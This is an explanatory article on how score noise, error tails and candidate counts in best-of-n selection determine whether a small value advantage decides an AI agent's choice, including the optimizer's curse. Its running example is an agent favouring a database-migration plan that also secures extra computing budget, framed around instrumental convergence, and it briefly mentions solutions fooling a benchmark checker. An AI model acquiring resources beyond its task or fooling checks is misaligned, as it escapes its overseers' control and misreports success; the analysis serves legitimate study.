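# Evaluator noise and whether small differences in value can decide what an AI does

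## How does noise in a score affect the choice between two nearly equal actions?

Many AI systems choose an action by generating several candidates, scoring each one and taking the highest-scoring one. Each score is an estimate and contains some error. When two actions are nearly equal in value, the error in their scores can be larger than the difference in value, and then the system sometimes chooses the worse action.

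Suppose an agent has two plans for moving a company's records to a new database. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first plan is worth 70. The second is worth 71 because it also secures a larger computing budget, which would help with this task and almost any later one. The scores the agent relies on are typically off by about 10 points.

A common argument holds that because resources help with many different goals (the instrumental convergence thesis), strong selection will lead an AI to acquire them even when the advantage is small. One objection is that a 1-point advantage looks too small to decide the choice when noise in the score causes 10-point errors.

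### Scorers and their errors

A *candidate* is one of the actions, plans or answers a system chooses among. Its *true value* is how good it is by the standard the score should measure, and a *scorer* is whatever assigns the scores. Some scorers are tests, such as a program that runs the agent's code and checks the output. A reward model is a neural network trained to output one number for the quality of an answer, and a judge model is a general language model prompted to give a grade. A system can also score its own candidates. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the model deepseek-v4-flash scored its own recorded attempts at command-line tasks, and choosing the highest-scored of five attempts solved about 78 of 89 tasks. Tests are usually the most trustworthy scorers, but they have errors too, and the same paper reports solutions that fooled the benchmark's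 official checker.

The standard way to select on such scores is *best-of-n selection*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as drawing n independent candidates from a model, computing the reward of each and returning the one with the highest reward. The paper gives a noiseless toy example in which a model has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. With n = 2, selection returns the better output three times in four, failing only when both draws are the worse one. The better output would win just as often if its reward were 0.001 instead of 1. The size of the advantage therefore affects the choice only when the scores contain error; with exact scores, the better candidate wins whenever it is drawn, however small its advantage.

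*Score error* is the score minus the true value, and σ is its standard deviation. This error has two parts. *Fresh noise* changes each time the scorer grades the same candidate, for instance because a judge model samples its words at random. *Persistent error* stays the same each time.

A judge's scores can have almost no noise between runs and still be wrong. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge model graded 20 responses twice and returned identical scores, yet in the main study 4.72% of its verdicts on single elements of an answer were mistaken. Rerunning a fixed prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. A different wording of the same instruction might have changed the score, but a deployed system uses one wording, so any error due to that wording remains in every run.

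The persistent part of the noise is often larger than the part that changes each time a judge scores the same sample. In a test from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, a judge scored the same samples ten times. The standard deviation of a single sample's scores was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. When three different judges scored the same samples, the standard deviation across judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. At least some of those judges must have made persistent errors, though part of their disagreement is that some judges give higher scores overall, which doesn't affect the choice between two actions.

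### The chance that the better action wins

Call the better plan A and the other plan B, and write Δ for the *advantage*, the difference in their true values. Suppose that the two score errors, e_A and e_B, are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent picks A when A's score is higher, which happens when

> Δ + e_A − e_B > 0.

The difference between two independent normal errors is itself normal. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2·σ. The chance of picking A is therefore

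> P(A) = Φ(Δ / (√2·σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. Only the ratio of the advantage to the error matters.

| Advantage relative to error (Δ/σ) | Chance of choosing the better action | Odds in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.12 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 11.7 to 1 |

The agent with the database is in the first row. It chooses the plan with the extra computing budget 53% of the time, which is close to a coin toss for a single decision. Here, an advantage is *decisive* if it raises the better action's chance of being chosen from 50% to at least 95%. Under these assumptions, that requires a Δ of about 2.33σ, so the plan with the extra computing budget would have to be better by 23 points.

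The meaning of the 53% depends on the kind of error. If all of the error is fresh noise, an agent that faced this same pair of plans a hundred times would choose the better one about 53 times. If all of it is persistent, the agent would choose the same plan every time it faced this pair, and the 53% is the share of many different pairs in which it would always choose the better plan.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone derived a general version of the formula above in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), for people comparing weights, shades of gray or samples of handwriting. He started from the observation that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. His simplest case, with equal and independent errors, is that formula solved for Δ. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) makes the same assumptions for AI, modeling the selected action as the one with the highest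 sum of true reward and independent normal noise from the verifier.

Real scorers' errors may not be normally distributed, but some evidence suggests that the formula is close. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model score recorded agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and compared successful runs with failed ones. The average gap in score, divided by the standard deviation of that gap, was 0.799. Applying Φ to this value predicts that the successful run scores higher in 79% of pairs, and the measured figure was 77.5%. The agreement is better evidence for the normal shape than for the amount of noise, because the standard deviation is taken across different pairs of runs and so combines score error with real variation in how far apart the runs were.

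Near-ties are common in practice. Sun and colleagues applied the same scoring method, with a different model as scorer, to 36 tasks, each with five recorded runs, some of which had passed and some failed. The median gap between the two highest scores was 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of the 36 gaps were below 0.02. Selecting by these scores found a passing run on 24 of the tasks. Their own system, in which language models work out what the task requires and then run checks on the delivered files, found one on 30. However, these were gaps in score, and on tasks like these a run that worked and a run that did not can have nearly equal scores. A scorer that uses only a narrow range of scores makes every Δ small in the units of the score, but this does no harm if the error shrinks in the same proportion.

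### The same noise as a temperature

There is a second common way to describe an imperfect choice. Instead of always taking the top score, a system can choose at random and favor higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines a version of best-of-n in which each candidate's chance of being the winner is proportional to e^(score/λ). This is the *softmax* or *logit* rule, and λ is its temperature. As λ approaches zero, the rule turns into ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows without limit, all candidates become equally likely. For two candidates with exact scores that differ by Δ,

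> P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/λ)),

so the odds in favor of A are e^(Δ/λ). Every additional λ of advantage multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

The softmax rule has deliberate randomness and exact scores. The agent with the two database plans has the reverse, a strict rule and noisy scores. For a choice between two actions the results are nearly the same, and comparing how fast each probability rises from one half gives the exchange rate. Under softmax, the slope at Δ = 0 is 1/(4λ). Under normal errors it is 1/(2√π·σ), or about 0.28/σ. The slopes are equal when

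> λ = (√π/2)·σ ≈ 0.89σ.

The *effective temperature* of a choice is the advantage needed to multiply the odds of the better kind of action by e, whatever the source of the randomness. A lower temperature means a more decisive system. Near a tie, a normal error of size σ gives an effective temperature of about 0.89σ. For the database agent, this is about 8.9 points, so one point of advantage multiplies the odds by e^(1/8.9), an increase of about 12%, which agrees with the table.

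Softmax also matches the noisy scorer closely when the advantage is well above zero. With λ = 0.89σ, softmax gives 53%, 64%, 76% and 91% for the four rows of the table, while the noisy scorer gives 53%, 64%, 76% and 92%. The match is poor for large advantages. At Δ = 4σ, the noisy scorer picks the worse action about twice in a thousand choices, and softmax picks it about eleven times. The temperature therefore describes close calls well but is a poor guide to how often a system makes gross mistakes.

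The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax rule in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities that does not mention noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that Luce's and Thurstone's theories make virtually identical predictions for choices between two options. The predictions become exactly equal if the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. Course slides from EPFL show that this happens when the errors come from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Their variance formula gives a temperature of 0.78σ for such errors, a little below the 0.89σ for normal ones. The shape of the error therefore somewhat changes the temperature that corresponds to a given amount of noise, but not the overall pattern of choice, at least among well-behaved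 distributions.

Some systems sample actions at a temperature λ from scores that also have noise σ. The two sources of randomness combine into an effective temperature of roughly √(λ² + 0.79σ²), so the larger one has most of the effect. If the scorer contributes more randomness than the sampling, setting λ to zero makes the choice only slightly more decisive.

### A small advantage always tilts the odds

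It is tempting to read the first row of the table as saying that an advantage well below the noise has no effect. That is wrong, and the formula shows why. Φ rises everywhere, so P(A) is above one half for every Δ greater than zero. Close to zero it is approximately

> P(A) ≈ 1/2 + 0.28·Δ/σ.

Halving the advantage halves the tilt. At no point does the tilt drop to nothing.

A tilt of 3 percentage points can't be detected from a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions like the one about the database, however, the agent would choose the plan with extra resources about 5,282 times. Chance would typically move that count by only about 50 either way, so the agent's lean toward resources would be clear. An advantage a tenth as large, or a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale, would need a hundred times as many decisions to show up as clearly. The agent would then choose the plan with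 extra resources about 502,800 times out of a million, give or take 500. The number of decisions needed grows with the square of σ/Δ. Detecting a tilt can therefore take a lot of data, but a widely used system makes a great many decisions.

Some theories do include a real threshold. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) contrasts Luce's 1959 model with his 1956 model, in which a person cannot tell two options apart when their values are close enough. The 1956 model does not say how the person then chooses. Horan combines the two models and applies the threshold to large differences in value, so clearly inferior options are never chosen, while among close options the better one keeps its slightly higher chance. Thurstone had already traced psychologists' "just noticeable difference" to the inconsistency of judgments from one occasion to the next, which makes it a point on a smooth curve.

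Coarse grades come closer to creating a true threshold, below which a difference in value has no effect. If an error-free scorer rounded down to whole tens, plans worth 70 and 71 would both get 70, and the agent would have to break the tie some other way. Kwok and colleagues report that judges with discrete scores tied on 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. But a small advantage would still matter across many decisions. If the values of plans are spread evenly over the scale, a 1-point difference crosses a boundary between grades in one pair out of ten. The better plan would win all of those pairs and, if ties are broken at random, half of the rest, or 55% overall. Adding noise before rounding would smooth out the threshold for individual pairs too.

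The large counts above assume, among other things, that the decisions are independent. If the agent faces the same two plans 10,000 times and its error is the same each time, it always makes the same choice, and that choice has a 47% chance of being wrong.

The errors must also average zero for each kind of action, a condition that is easier to overlook. A scorer might mark down every plan that acquires resources by 2 points on average, perhaps because its training data contained complaints about such plans. The 1-point advantage would then become a 1-point handicap, and the agent would choose the resource plan 47% of the time, however many decisions it made. Unlike random noise, a bias can reverse which plan the agent favors, and the smaller the advantage, the smaller the bias needed. Bias therefore seems a better objection to the argument from small advantages than noise alone, though a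 bias in favor of acquiring resources would increase the advantage instead.

### Errors that both actions share cancel out

So far the two errors have been independent. Often they are not. Write each error as a shared part and a part of its own, e_A = c + u_A and e_B = c + u_B. The agent compares

> (true value of A + c + u_A) − (true value of B + c + u_B) = Δ + u_A − u_B,

and c has disappeared. It could be 10 points or 1,000 without changing a single choice. Only the error in the *difference* counts, so the σ in the table should be the standard deviation of the unshared part.

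This could change the answer for the agent with the database. Its two plans may share nearly all their steps. If the 10-point error comes almost entirely from those steps, say from a wrong guess about the quality of the old records, then both scores are wrong by nearly the same amount. Suppose each plan's own error is only half a point. The ratio Δ/σ is then 2 instead of 0.1, and the agent chooses the plan that secures the extra budget 92% of the time, even though each score is as inaccurate as before. Comparing Δ with the total error in a score, as the objection from noise does, can therefore greatly overstate the effect of noise on the choice.

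Shared error makes the choice reliable only when the two scores share nearly all of it. Thurstone's full law contains a correlation r between the two errors, and with equal error sizes the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r). His example of a positive correlation is an observer in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples. A correlation of 0.9 raises the agent's 53% only to 59%, and reaching 92% takes a correlation of about 0.998. A correlation that high is plausible for two plans that differ in one step, but much less plausible for plans that approach the task differently. For complex specimens such as handwriting, Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero. He also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which seeing one item as unusually fine lowers the perceived quality of the other. Contrast makes r negative, which adds noise to the comparison.

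The error shared by all of a judge model's scores can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, yet every judge's correlation with human grades was between 0.47 and 0.56. That gap could decide whether a student reaches a pass mark, but it doesn't affect which of two essays is picked as better if the same judge grades both. Correcting the judges against human grades removed the offset but not their disagreements about particular essays, which do affect the choice.

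*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) puts numbers on a similar split, with models from seven providers scoring the same texts. Differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. Another 33.4% came from stable differences in level between providers, and the remaining 32.2% from noise and from particular models reading particular texts differently. In a comparison made by one model the provider's level cancels. What is left divides about evenly between differences that the models agree on and the residual, which is a good deal better than the raw scores suggest and still far from clean. (Agreement among models is not the same as true value, of course. They may share mistakes.)

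Good agreement with a reference can also make a judge look better at choosing between answers than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that best-of-n depends on the relative order of the candidates for one prompt, not on absolute calibration. A judge might track quality well across many prompts, because it gives low scores to answers on hard prompts and high scores to answers on easy ones, but still be bad at ordering four answers to the same prompt. Its overall correlation with the truth would then be an unreliable guide to σ.

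Comparing two answers side by side may cancel more error than grading them separately, and a study of two small, older judge models is consistent with this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) presented 29 pairs of good answers to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each. When the judges graded the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average difference within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and over all the pairs neither judge's grades showed a statistically significant difference between the first answers and the second. But when the judges compared the two answers directly, an average of 86% of the repetitions agreed with the majority verdict.

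Yagubyan takes the mismatch as a warning that forced choices make weak preferences look strong. Another possible explanation is that seeing both answers at once removes error that separate grades contain. Or the comparison may add a persistent error, such as a bias toward one answer's style, which would make the verdicts steadier but no more correct. Repeating the judgments cannot by itself distinguish these explanations, because a judge that makes the same mistake each time is as consistent as one that is right.

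Errors also fail to cancel when different scorers grade the two actions. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing a judge with another version from the same provider changed scores by as much as 133 points. If an agent scored one action before such an update and the other after it, the difference between their scores would include the whole change.

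## Does drawing more candidates make a small difference decisive?

An agent can draft a hundred ways of moving the company's records, score them all and take the best. The argument from small advantages relies on strong selection of this kind. When the scoring errors are normally distributed, extra candidates raise the better kind of plan's chance of winning, but very slowly. With a 1-point advantage and 10-point errors, it wins 53% of the time with two candidates and 62% with a million. With other error distributions, extra candidates may make the advantage decisive within a few hundred draws, or they may move the chance of winning back toward 50%.

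These results assume that the errors are independent of true value and equally large for all candidates. Unequal errors can reverse the results, as a later section explains.

### A hundred plans of two kinds

Suppose the agent drafts n plans. Half secure the extra computing budget (kind A) and half do not (kind B). Every A plan is worth 71 and every B plan 70, so Δ = 1, and each score has an independent normal error with σ = 10.

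Only the leading plan of each kind matters. A wins if its largest error plus Δ exceeds B's largest error. At Δ = 0 this happens half the time. A small Δ changes the outcome only where B's leader would otherwise have won by less than Δ, so the gain in probability is Δ times the probability density of a tie between the two leaders. Write f(x) for the density of a single error and F(x) for the chance that an error falls below x. The largest of n/2 errors has density (n/2)·f·F^(n/2 − 1), and the density of a tie is the integral of its square:

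> (n²/4) ∫ f(x)² F(x)^(n−2) dx.

Near even odds, the natural logarithm of the odds rises four times as fast as the probability. The slope of the log-odds at Δ = 0 is therefore

> slope = n² ∫ f(x)² F(x)^(n−2) dx.

Integration by parts simplifies this. The product (n−1)·f·F^(n−2) is the derivative of F^(n−1), and a normal density vanishes at both ends, so

> slope = −(n²/(n−1)) ∫ f′(x) F(x)^(n−1) dx.

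For a normal density, f′(x) = −(x/σ²)·f(x). After this substitution the integral contains n·f·F^(n−1), which is the density of the largest of all n errors. What remains is the average of that largest error, divided by σ²:

> slope = (n/(n−1)) · κₙ/σ.

Here κₙ is the *expected maximum*, the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The effective temperature is one divided by the slope. For n = 2, κₙ is 0.56 and the factor in front is 2, so the effective temperature is 0.89σ, as in the two-plan case.

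| Candidates (n) | κₙ | Effective temperature | Chance that the better kind wins at Δ = 0.1σ | Advantage needed to win 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89σ | 53% | 2.3σ |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.58σ | 54% | 1.6σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.39σ | 56% | 1.1σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.31σ | 58% | 0.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.21σ | 62% | 0.6σ |

Drawing a hundred plans instead of two lowers the advantage needed to decide the database agent's choice from 23 points to 11. But a 1-point advantage needs a κₙ of about 29 to win 95% of the time. The largest of n normal draws averages 29 standard deviations only when n is roughly 10^190, which is more candidates than any system will ever draw.

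More candidates increase A's advantage only slowly because the advantage depends on how far the winning score lies above the average, and that distance grows slowly. With 100 candidates, the winning score is typically about 2.5σ above the average. An A plan can reach that score with an error one point (0.1σ) smaller than a B plan needs, and the smaller error is more common by a factor of about e^(2.5 × 0.1), or 1.28. So the odds in favor of A are about 1.28 to 1. Doubling the log-odds would require a winning score 5σ above the average, which takes about two million candidates.

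In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) obtain the same rate for a contest between correct and incorrect answers. If the scores of both groups are normal with equal spread, the group with the higher mean becomes almost certain to win as n grows. The chance of failure falls roughly as e^(−(Δ/σ)·√(2 ln n)), multiplied by the initial odds against the better group. (√(2 ln n) is approximately κₙ when n is very large.) The paper describes this kind of convergence as polynomial, but with equal spreads the exponent shrinks as n grows, so the chance of failure falls more slowly than any fixed power of n. A perfect selector would fail only if no candidate were correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n.

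The initial odds matter too, and an even split is a generous assumption for plans that acquire resources. Suppose each draft has only a 1% chance of being such a plan. With 100 candidates and a 1-point advantage, selection again multiplies the odds by about 1.28, so the share of choices that go to resource plans rises from 1% to 1.3%.

### The error tail decides the limit

The derivation used the normal distribution only at the end. For any smooth density f that falls to zero at both ends, the slope is n/(n−1) times the average of −f′(x)/f(x), where x is the largest of the n errors. This ratio, the *steepness*, is the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls at x. Drawing more candidates pushes the winner's error further into the tail, so the effect on the slope depends on whether steepness rises or falls there.

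A normal tail has steepness x/σ², which grows with x. An exponential tail has constant steepness. A power-law tail, in which the chance of an error above x falls like x^(−α), has a steepness of about (α+1)/x, which shrinks toward zero as x grows. If the error has a hard upper limit, its density can drop abruptly to zero there, which adds a term that grows with n to the integration by parts.

The next table compares five error distributions for the database agent, all with a standard deviation of 10 points. When errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, noisy choice follows the softmax rule exactly. The Laplace distribution is symmetric and has exponential tails, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has power-law tails.

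| Error distribution | Effective temperature, 2 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates | Chance that a 1-point advantage wins with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.7 | 0.34 | 0.00003 | 100% |
| Normal | 8.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Gumbel | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 53% |
| Laplace | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 54% |
| Student's t (3) | 6.3 | 8.4 | about 170 | 50% |

The rows all have the same σ and hardly differ with two candidates, but they differ enormously with a million. Under uniform errors, about 160 candidates are enough to make the 1-point advantage decisive, compared with 10^190 under normal errors. Measuring σ alone therefore gives a fair idea of how a scorer will choose between two plans, but almost no idea of how it will choose among a very large number.

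Yellott proved in 1977 that the Gumbel row is unique. The proof begins with a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the person is instead offered k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, and may still take only one drink, it seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should not change. When each drink's score is its value plus an independent error from one common distribution with no upper or lower limit, the chances stay the same for every k and every set of values only if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential.

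The proof uses the largest error in each group of cups. If a single error falls below x with probability F(x), the largest of k errors does so with probability F(x)^k. For the chances to stay the same, this new distribution must be the original one shifted by a constant. Gumbel errors have this property, and the shift is the same for coffee, tea and milk, so it cancels. The largest of k normal errors also shifts upward, but it varies less than a single error does. With 50 cups of each kind, its standard deviation is about 0.46σ, so a given difference in value affects the choice more. If coffee is better than tea by one σ and there is no milk, coffee wins 76% of the time with one cup of each and about 94% with fifty. Yellott also shows that if the errors have a hard limit, the best drink always wins once k is large enough.

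The everyday intuition about the cups does hold when the cups are identical. A person who misjudges coffee will presumably misjudge every cup of it in the same way, so extra cups add no new errors and change nothing. The same applies to an agent whose hundred drafts are near-copies that a scorer misjudges alike. The n in the tables counts only candidates with separate errors, which may be far fewer than the number of drafts.

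Economists arrived at the same integral from the study of prices. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of competition on prices with numerous firms*, consider n firms that sell the same good to a buyer whose view of each firm's product contains random noise. The buyer takes the product with the highest perceived value minus price, so cutting the price by Δ works just like an advantage of Δ. If buyers hardly notice small price differences, a firm loses few customers by charging more. The markup over cost in equilibrium equals

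> 1 / (n(n−1) ∫ f(x)² F(x)^(n−2) dx),

which is the effective temperature multiplied by n/(n−1).

Their results therefore carry over to candidates. The markup falls as 1/n under uniform noise and as 1/√(ln n) under normal noise. It settles at a constant under Gumbel noise, does not change under exponential noise, and rises as more firms enter under lognormal or power-law noise. With normal noise, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only about halves the markup, and Gabaix and colleagues calculate that with a million firms it would still be 32% of its 10-firm level. These ratios match the κₙ column above.

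When there are many firms, the markup is approximately equal or proportional to the average gap between the best and second-best draws of noise. A small advantage changes the choice when it is larger than the gap between the top two candidates. With normal errors, the average gap shrinks slowly as the number of candidates grows. With exponential errors, it is the same for 10 candidates as for 10,000. With heavy-tailed errors, the gap tends to grow, so an extra point of true value makes less and less difference.

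### True value at extreme scores

These calculations concern the kind of plan that wins. A theorem published in October 2026 gives the average true value of the winner, for candidates with any range of values that has an upper and a lower limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take the score to be the true value v plus an independent error, and write λ for the steepness that the error tail approaches far out. As n grows, the winner's average true value approaches

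> E[v·e^(λv)] / E[e^(λv)],

where E is the average over all candidates before selection. This is the average that a softmax choice with temperature 1/λ would achieve if it saw the true values without error.

The limit takes three forms:

- Under normal errors λ is infinite, the corresponding temperature is zero, and the winner's value approaches the top of the range.
- Under Laplace errors of scale b, λ is 1/b. The winner's value levels off at a plateau, the same one that softmax at temperature b would reach.
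- Under heavy-tailed errors λ is zero. The winner's value returns to the plain average, as if the agent had picked a plan at random.

If the agent's plans are worth 70 or 71 with equal probability, the three limits are 71, about 70.54 and 70.5. For Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 10 (scale b = 7.1), the agent's chance of choosing a plan worth 71 levels off at about 54%, however many plans it drafts. That is only slightly better than the 50% it would get by choosing at random.

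Suppose a plan scores 110 and is worth either 71, with an error of 39, or 70, with an error of 40. How much more probable the smaller error is depends on how steeply the tail of the error distribution falls. Under normal errors, the ratio between the two probabilities keeps growing with the score, so a high enough score almost certainly came from one of the best plans. Under Laplace errors, the ratio stays the same: an error of 39 is 15% more probable than one of 40, and an error of 139 is 15% more probable than one of 140. Under a power law, the two errors become almost equally probable as the score grows, so a very high score is almost no evidence of which value the plan has.

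How fast the limit is approached matters as much as the limit. Gui and colleagues show that if the tail is exactly exponential beyond some point, the gap to the plateau shrinks geometrically, so later candidates add almost nothing. With normal errors and only two possible values, the gap shrinks more slowly than any power of n, at the same rate as in the contest between correct and incorrect answers.

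When the evaluator's errors have heavy tails, there is a best number of candidates, and it can be small. Gui and colleagues computed it for two equally likely values and Student's t errors. The best number was 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five, and the size of the errors barely affected it. For the database agent with three degrees of freedom, the better kind has less than a 55% chance even at the best number. Finding that number would therefore help the agent only slightly, and drawing far more drafts would erase the gain.

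Their simulations drew up to 512 candidates with uniformly distributed true values. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's value rose and then fell at every correlation between score and value that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, even though the theorem guarantees an eventual return to the average. A t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom looks very nearly normal, so its heavy tail is easy to miss.

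The theorem requires a limit on true value, which a scale from 0 to 100 provides. Some goods, such as the profit from a trading plan, have no obvious limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the unlimited case by taking the average true value of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold indefinitely. This differs slightly from best-of-n, but it also selects only extreme scores. If the error is independent of value and its tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, average true value grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, average true value returns to what it was without selection.

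The proof for heavy tails uses the well-known fact that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, usually only one of them is enormous. If error has the heavier tail, the enormous one is nearly always the error, and the true value is ordinary. With light-tailed errors, an enormous sum is more likely to come from value and error both being large. The pessimistic result for heavy tails does not apply if extremely good plans are more common than extremely large errors.

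### How far out the normal shape holds

The figure of 10^190 candidates assumes that the errors stay normal out to 29 standard deviations. Nobody can know that about a real scorer, and it is almost certainly false. The figure suggests that normal errors will not make the advantage decisive in practice, but it is a poor forecast of what would happen with that many candidates.

Gui and colleagues prove that if a normal error distribution contains any heavy-tailed component, however small its share, the winner's value eventually returns to the average as the number of candidates grows. A smaller share only means that this takes more candidates. Suppose that one score in 100,000 is wildly wrong, perhaps because the judge model mistakes a stray number in the plan for the plan's grade. With 100 candidates, no more than one selection in 1,000 includes such a score. With a million candidates, a typical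 selection includes about ten, and one of them probably wins. Gui and colleagues conclude that even if the winner's value rises up to some number of candidates, this is no evidence that it will keep rising with more.

There is little direct evidence on tails, and it comes from small models. Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. When the same reward model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the tail was heavier than normal, and tests for a truly heavy tail were ambiguous. These scores combine value and error, but a light tail in the sum makes a heavy tail in the error unlikely. The larger problem is that a sample of 16,000 answers could easily fail to contain an error that occurs once in 100,000 scores, so the result supports the normal rows of the tables only up to perhaps a few thousand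 candidates.

Many scorers also have a top grade, which changes the limit in another way. If the agent's judge cannot give more than 100, a plan worth 71 reaches the ceiling when its error is at least 29 points, and a plan worth 70 when its error is at least 30. Under normal errors with σ = 10, this happens to 0.19% of the A plans and 0.13% of the B plans. With tens of thousands of candidates, many plans tie at 100. If the agent breaks ties at random, the better kind wins about 58% of the time, and more candidates no longer help. In the uniform case, the cap is on the error instead of the score, so a plan's highest possible score rises with its true value. The best plans can then reach scores that the others can't, and with enough candidates the better kind wins every time.

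### Differences among plans of the same kind

So far we have assumed that every plan with the extra budget is worth exactly 71, but real plans of the same kind vary in value. Some plans with the extra budget are badly designed, and some without it are excellent. This variation limits the effect of a small average advantage even if the scorer makes no errors.

The mathematics is unchanged. Gabaix and colleagues point out that their analysis applies whether the noise comes from buyers' mistakes or from real differences in taste, and the same holds for candidates. Let τ be the standard deviation of true value among plans of one kind, equal for both kinds, and let the variation be normal. A plan's score then varies around the average for its kind with standard deviation √(τ² + σ²), and this takes the place of σ in the formula:

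> effective temperature = ((n−1)/n) · √(τ² + σ²)/κₙ.

Suppose that τ is 10 points and the scorer is perfect. The best of 100 plans then secures the extra budget 56% of the time, as in the table but with the roles of error and variation exchanged. The agent makes no mistake in the other 44% of cases, because the best plan really is one without the extra budget. This happens so often because the 1-point difference between the averages is small compared with the differences between individual plans.

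A better scorer may therefore do little to help candidates of a kind with a small average advantage win more often. If τ and σ are both 10 points, the better kind wins 54% of the time with 100 candidates, and removing all of the error raises this only to 56%. If τ is 1 point and σ is 10, removing the error raises the figure from 56% to about 94%. Predicting whether improved evaluation will make an agent favor resources more strongly requires knowing both τ and σ.

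When plans differ in true value, the result of strong selection depends on the best plans of each kind, not on the averages. If both kinds vary equally, as here, the kind with the higher average also has the better top plans. But if plans without the extra budget varied more in quality, they could make up most of the very best candidates despite a lower average, and a perfect scorer choosing among enough drafts would then usually pick one of them.

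The way the agent produces its candidates can remove this obstacle. Suppose it writes 50 different plans and then adds a second version of each that also secures the extra budget, at a gain of 1 point. However much the 50 plans vary, each now has an alternative that is better by a point, so a perfect scorer would always choose a version with the extra budget. It would do so even if the gain were a thousandth of a point. With an imperfect scorer, only the error that the two versions of a plan do not share matters. If that error is half a point, as for the earlier pair of nearly identical plans, the version with the extra budget wins about 92% of the time, even if τ and the total error are both 10 points. A 1-point gain therefore influences the choice much more when the agent can add it to whichever plan it already prefers than when it is an average advantage over a pool of unrelated plans.

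## How much of the winner's apparent lead is real?

If an agent uses the winning plan's score to predict how well the plan will work, the prediction will be too high on average, even if the scorer has no tendency to overrate plans. The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real equals the reliability of the scores, if value and error are both normally distributed. When language models chose among rewrites of their own instructions by testing them on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real.

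### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose the agent drafts ten plans that are all worth exactly 70, and each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each score is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero. But the agent keeps the plan with the highest score, and that score usually has a large positive error. It averages 85.4, because the largest of ten errors is on average κₙ = 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The tendency of a selected candidate's score to exceed its true value is called the *winner's curse*, or optimizer's curse.

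Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces a 2006 example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85. The winner's lead is entirely error, but choosing that option does no harm because the other two are worth the same.

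The curse doesn't depend on the options being equal or the errors being normal, as a short proof by Ben-Haim shows. Call the winner W and the truly best option B, and let an option's error be its score minus its true value. W's score is at least as high as B's, because W won, and W's true value is at most B's. So W's error is at least B's error. B is a fixed option with an unbiased score, so its error averages zero, and W's error must average zero or more.

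An error that all options share does not, on average, inflate the winner's estimate. Smith and Winkler imagined two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner then looks better than it is. If the errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero.

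When the options differ in true value, the best one wins more often and the optimizer's curse shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007) give the figures for three evenly spaced options in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

| Gap between neighboring options | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 0.4σ | 0.78σ | 50% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
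| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

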